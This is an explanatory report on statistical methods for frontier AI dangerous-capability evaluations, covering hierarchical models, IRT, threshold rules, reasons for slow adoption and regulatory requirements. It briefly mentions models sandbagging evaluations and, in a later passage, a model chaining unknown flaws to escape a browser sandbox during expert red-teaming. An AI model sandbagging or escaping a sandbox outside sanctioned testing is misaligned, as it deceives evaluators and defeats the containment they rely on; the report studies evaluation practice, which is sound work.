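The UK AI Security Institute has concentrated on getting more from small amounts of data. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, presented a statistical framework and free software for evaluations in which results come in groups. An AI model may make several attempts at each task, the tasks belong to families, and the families belong to broader fields such as cybersecurity. A typical model of this kind has the form:

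log(p/(1 − p)) = overall level + family effect + task effect + effect of test conditions

Here p is the chance of success. If the formula has only one term for each AI model and one for each task, it is the IRT formula with the same discrimination for every task. The institute's tools are therefore closer to psychometrics than a reader would guess from their name.

The main benefit is partial pooling, in which results from one family of tasks inform the estimates for the others. In a simplified example, a model passes about 40% of attempts in most families of cyber tasks but fails all four attempts in a new one. Those four failures alone would give an estimated success rate of zero. If the other families agree closely enough to count as much as ten attempts at a 40% success rate, the estimate becomes 4 successes in 14 attempts, or 29%. If the model had failed 40 attempts instead of four,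 the estimate would be 8%, because the new family's own results would outweigh the rest.

This caution is useful in an inability argument, because a few failures no longer look like proof. But pooling could also hide an unusual strength. If the model had passed all four attempts, the same calculation would give 57%. Evaluators worried about a sudden jump in one hazardous skill should therefore also report the unpooled result.

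*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with three simpler ways to calculate uncertainty. On an agentic benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from the cluster bootstrap, the best-known alternative that also accounts for the grouping. Even so, the paper describes hierarchical models as "largely absent from AI evaluation practice".

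Luettgau and colleagues also criticize thresholds that developers define as a single score. If the threshold is 25% correct, few people would consider 24.9% harmless and 25.1% dangerous. Luettgau and colleagues propose judging by the probability that a model's true success rate is above the threshold. If a model answers 24 of 100 questions correctly, and the evaluator had no earlier view of its true success rate, that probability is about 44%. With 26 correct answers, it is about 62%.

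A developer could commit to act whenever that chance exceeded 10%. The model could then answer at most 19 of the 100 questions correctly without triggering action, or at most two on a 20-question test. This rule requires a developer with a short test to accept a wider margin or write more questions, whereas a fixed pass mark gives it no reason to do either. Anthropic still uses fixed marks to decide which virology results are notable.

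### Why adoption has been slow

No developer seems to have explained publicly why it doesn't use ability profiles. Evaluators have described several constraints on their work, but we can only infer that those constraints slowed adoption.

| Possible reason | Basis |
|---|---|
| Thresholds concern real-world effects | Stated in developers' frameworks |
| Simpler tests were enough | Inferred from developers' accounts of their practice |
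| Test items and detailed results are secret | Partly stated by evaluators |
| There are few models to calibrate on | Stated by IRT researchers |
| Testing windows are short | Stated by developers and METR |
| Agentic tasks are scarce and expensive | Stated by METR and the UK institute |
| Few evaluators have the training | Inferred |
| Loose judgments leave developers more discretion | Inferred from critics' complaints |
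| Elicitation mattered more | Inferred |

An ability score doesn't directly show whether a model meets a threshold defined by the real-world help it could give. When Anthropic judged in September that Claude Opus 5.5 fell short of the upper biology threshold, it cited weaknesses that limited the model's ability to replace scarce experts. It had earlier considered several of the same weaknesses disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. A biologist reading transcripts can spot such failures without an ability scale. However, developers have used multiple-choice biology tests for years, and those don't measure real-world help either.

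Developers also had little need for a scale while simple tests gave clear answers. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum reported that comparing a model with an earlier one took only days and was often enough for models behind the frontier. Some developers skipped the full assessment for any model trained with less than a set amount of computing power, unless it had specialized abilities.

When a developer could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, it could apply safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI did this with the reasoning version of GPT-5, which it treated as High in biology without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models, including the fastest and cheapest one, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. Once the safeguards are in place, a more exact estimate of ability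 is unlikely to change the decision.

This explanation best fits the pattern of adoption. Anthropic began using an index for automated AI research, where its scored tests had saturated and the threshold concerned the pace of progress. It did not need one for the lower biology threshold, because it could apply safeguards and proceed.

The type of data each method requires may also explain why indices came first. An index needs only a total score for each benchmark, which developers often publish. IRT applied to individual questions needs every model's result on every question, and ADeLe also needs the text of each question so that an annotator can rate it. Hazardous tests keep their questions and question-level results secret, so few outsiders can get either.

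Access rules can make the problem worse. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators withheld their private questions from that model because Anthropic would keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic's filters also blocked some test questions or sent them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. An analyst who missed the switch would be estimating the ability of a mixture of two models. But secrecy is a poor explanation for why developers themselves have seldom used these methods, since they have detailed results for their own models and can test versions without the filters.

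One obstacle is the small number of models. Tests for people often have thousands of test-takers, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had only 192 models, and their item estimates held up poorly in a second sample until they added statistical priors. Such estimates are unstable because, if an item happens to separate the strong models perfectly from the weak ones in a small sample, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. In the next sample, one unexpected answer brings it down.

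The priors remove much of this problem, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend them as standard practice. They collected model answers through a commercial service that gives access to many companies' models. A developer could hardly do the same with hazardous questions, because that would reveal the questions to all those companies. The shortage of models is therefore a good reason to be wary of IRT on hazardous tests, but it doesn't explain why developers have neglected ADeLe, which can estimate ability without a population of models.

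*Short testing windows and long tasks.* According to the Frontier Model Forum, testing for a bottleneck can take from a few days to a couple of weeks once the evaluators have the model. Evaluators can't write new scales and annotate new tasks in that time, but a developer could do both beforehand. Running an existing battery of text questions takes little time, and adaptive testing would shorten it further. Short windows are a bigger problem for long agentic tasks.

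Cost is a more serious obstacle for those tasks. Luettgau and colleagues note that solving a single task in some benchmarks can easily use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. At $200 an attempt, running 100 models eight times each on 40 tasks would cost $6.4 million. Using ten models and three attempts each would reduce the cost to $240,000 but make the item estimates very unstable. Hierarchical models suit such limited data better than full IRT, which may be why the UK institute chose them.

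Few evaluators are trained in these methods, and many don't yet use simpler statistics either. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes the usual practice as either reporting no uncertainty estimates or calculating them from AI graders' raw scores without correcting for the graders' errors. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford text, argues that benchmark designers often work without formal notions of validity or reliability. Luettgau and colleagues rate the quality checks for their own method as highly demanding. UK AISI has tried to lower this barrier by building its *HiBayES* software to read the logs of Inspect, a tool for running AI evaluations.

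Lack of training can't fully explain why frontier evaluators seldom use these methods, because the largest developers employ many skilled statisticians and Anthropic built an index from hundreds of benchmarks. A developer that considered profiles important could hire people to produce them.

### Discretion and elicitation

Developers may also prefer judgments that leave them room to decide. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's threshold assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes", though they usually lead to good decisions. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the upper biology threshold, but asks what higher number would have triggered it. Publishing a required margin on an ability scale would force a developer to answer that question in advance.

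The Mythos 5.1 card shows how much room developers have to interpret a result. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets instead of people. Both reasons are sound, but a developer that can set aside a high score because the test is unrealistic should be equally ready to set aside a reassuring score from the same test.

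*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* similarly criticizes OpenAI's threshold for accelerated research, because OpenAI doesn't define a "generational improvement" or say how many months "several months" is, and because no outside evaluator tested this category for GPT-5.5. The post proposes a halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months. That rule would be clearer, but two months is more than 300 working hours, and in May METR considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. A developer could therefore dispute the measurement instead of the definition.

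There is no direct evidence that developers avoid these methods to keep their discretion, and they have sometimes used that discretion against their own commercial interests. OpenAI restricted its use of Astra before it had confirmed the model's abilities, and Anthropic declared its research threshold met on the basis of a forecast. The Frontier Model Forum also gives a practical reason for flexibility, which is that evaluators often discover flaws in a test only while running it. A developer that records its methods and scoring criteria before an evaluation, as some do, could keep that flexibility by publishing its original plan with a dated list of changes and the reason for each.

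Evaluators may also have been right to put elicitation first. A better scaffold more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's best result on the kernel test, and no statistical method would have revealed that gain from results with the standard scaffold. An evaluator with two weeks and a small team could reasonably use them to improve prompts and tools.

The Astra decision supports this view. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI used both benchmarks and expert-led testing. In one assessment, the model combined previously unknown flaws into an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the machine. The sandbox is meant to isolate web pages from the rest of the computer. Such a demonstration is strong evidence that a model has a capability, and an ability index would have added little to it.

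To claim that a model *cannot* do something, or soon will, evaluators need both good elicitation and good statistics. The two also compete less than they seem to. UK AISI's *Science of Evaluations* page lists a protocol for elicitation experiments alongside HiBayES, and Luettgau and colleagues suggest using their framework to estimate how much a scaffold or an instruction to sandbag changes the results. With partial pooling, an evaluator could estimate this from fewer runs and use the runs saved to try more configurations.

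### What regulators ask for

Regulators have so far asked for rigorous evaluations without choosing a statistical method. The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, using standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories agree to define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities and to run evaluations with high scientific rigor, including internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. They also agree to elicit as much capability from a model as realistic attackers could, and to guard against sandbagging.

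The code lists benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies as examples of suitable methods. A company could use an ability profile as evidence of validity, but the code does not require one. The code also allows lighter treatment of a model that resembles one already judged safe if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. A company must estimate that margin to show that it is negligible, which is a direct reason to use the institute's kind of statistics.

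California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act instead requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, but lets them choose the method. Anthropic says in the Mythos 5.1 card that it uses a single compliance framework for both the California law and the EU code, and that it engages outside evaluators under that framework. NIST, the US federal standards agency, has published voluntary guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. The Frontier Model Forum drew on this guidance for its 2025 report.

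Much will depend on how European regulators interpret "state of the art". If they take it to mean common practice, a company might comply by reporting scores without error bars. If they take it to mean the best available methods, a company would have to explain why it had not used hierarchical models, which are free and already work with a common evaluation tool. Regulators would find it harder to insist on ability profiles, because nobody has yet shown that they improve a judgment about a dangerous capability.
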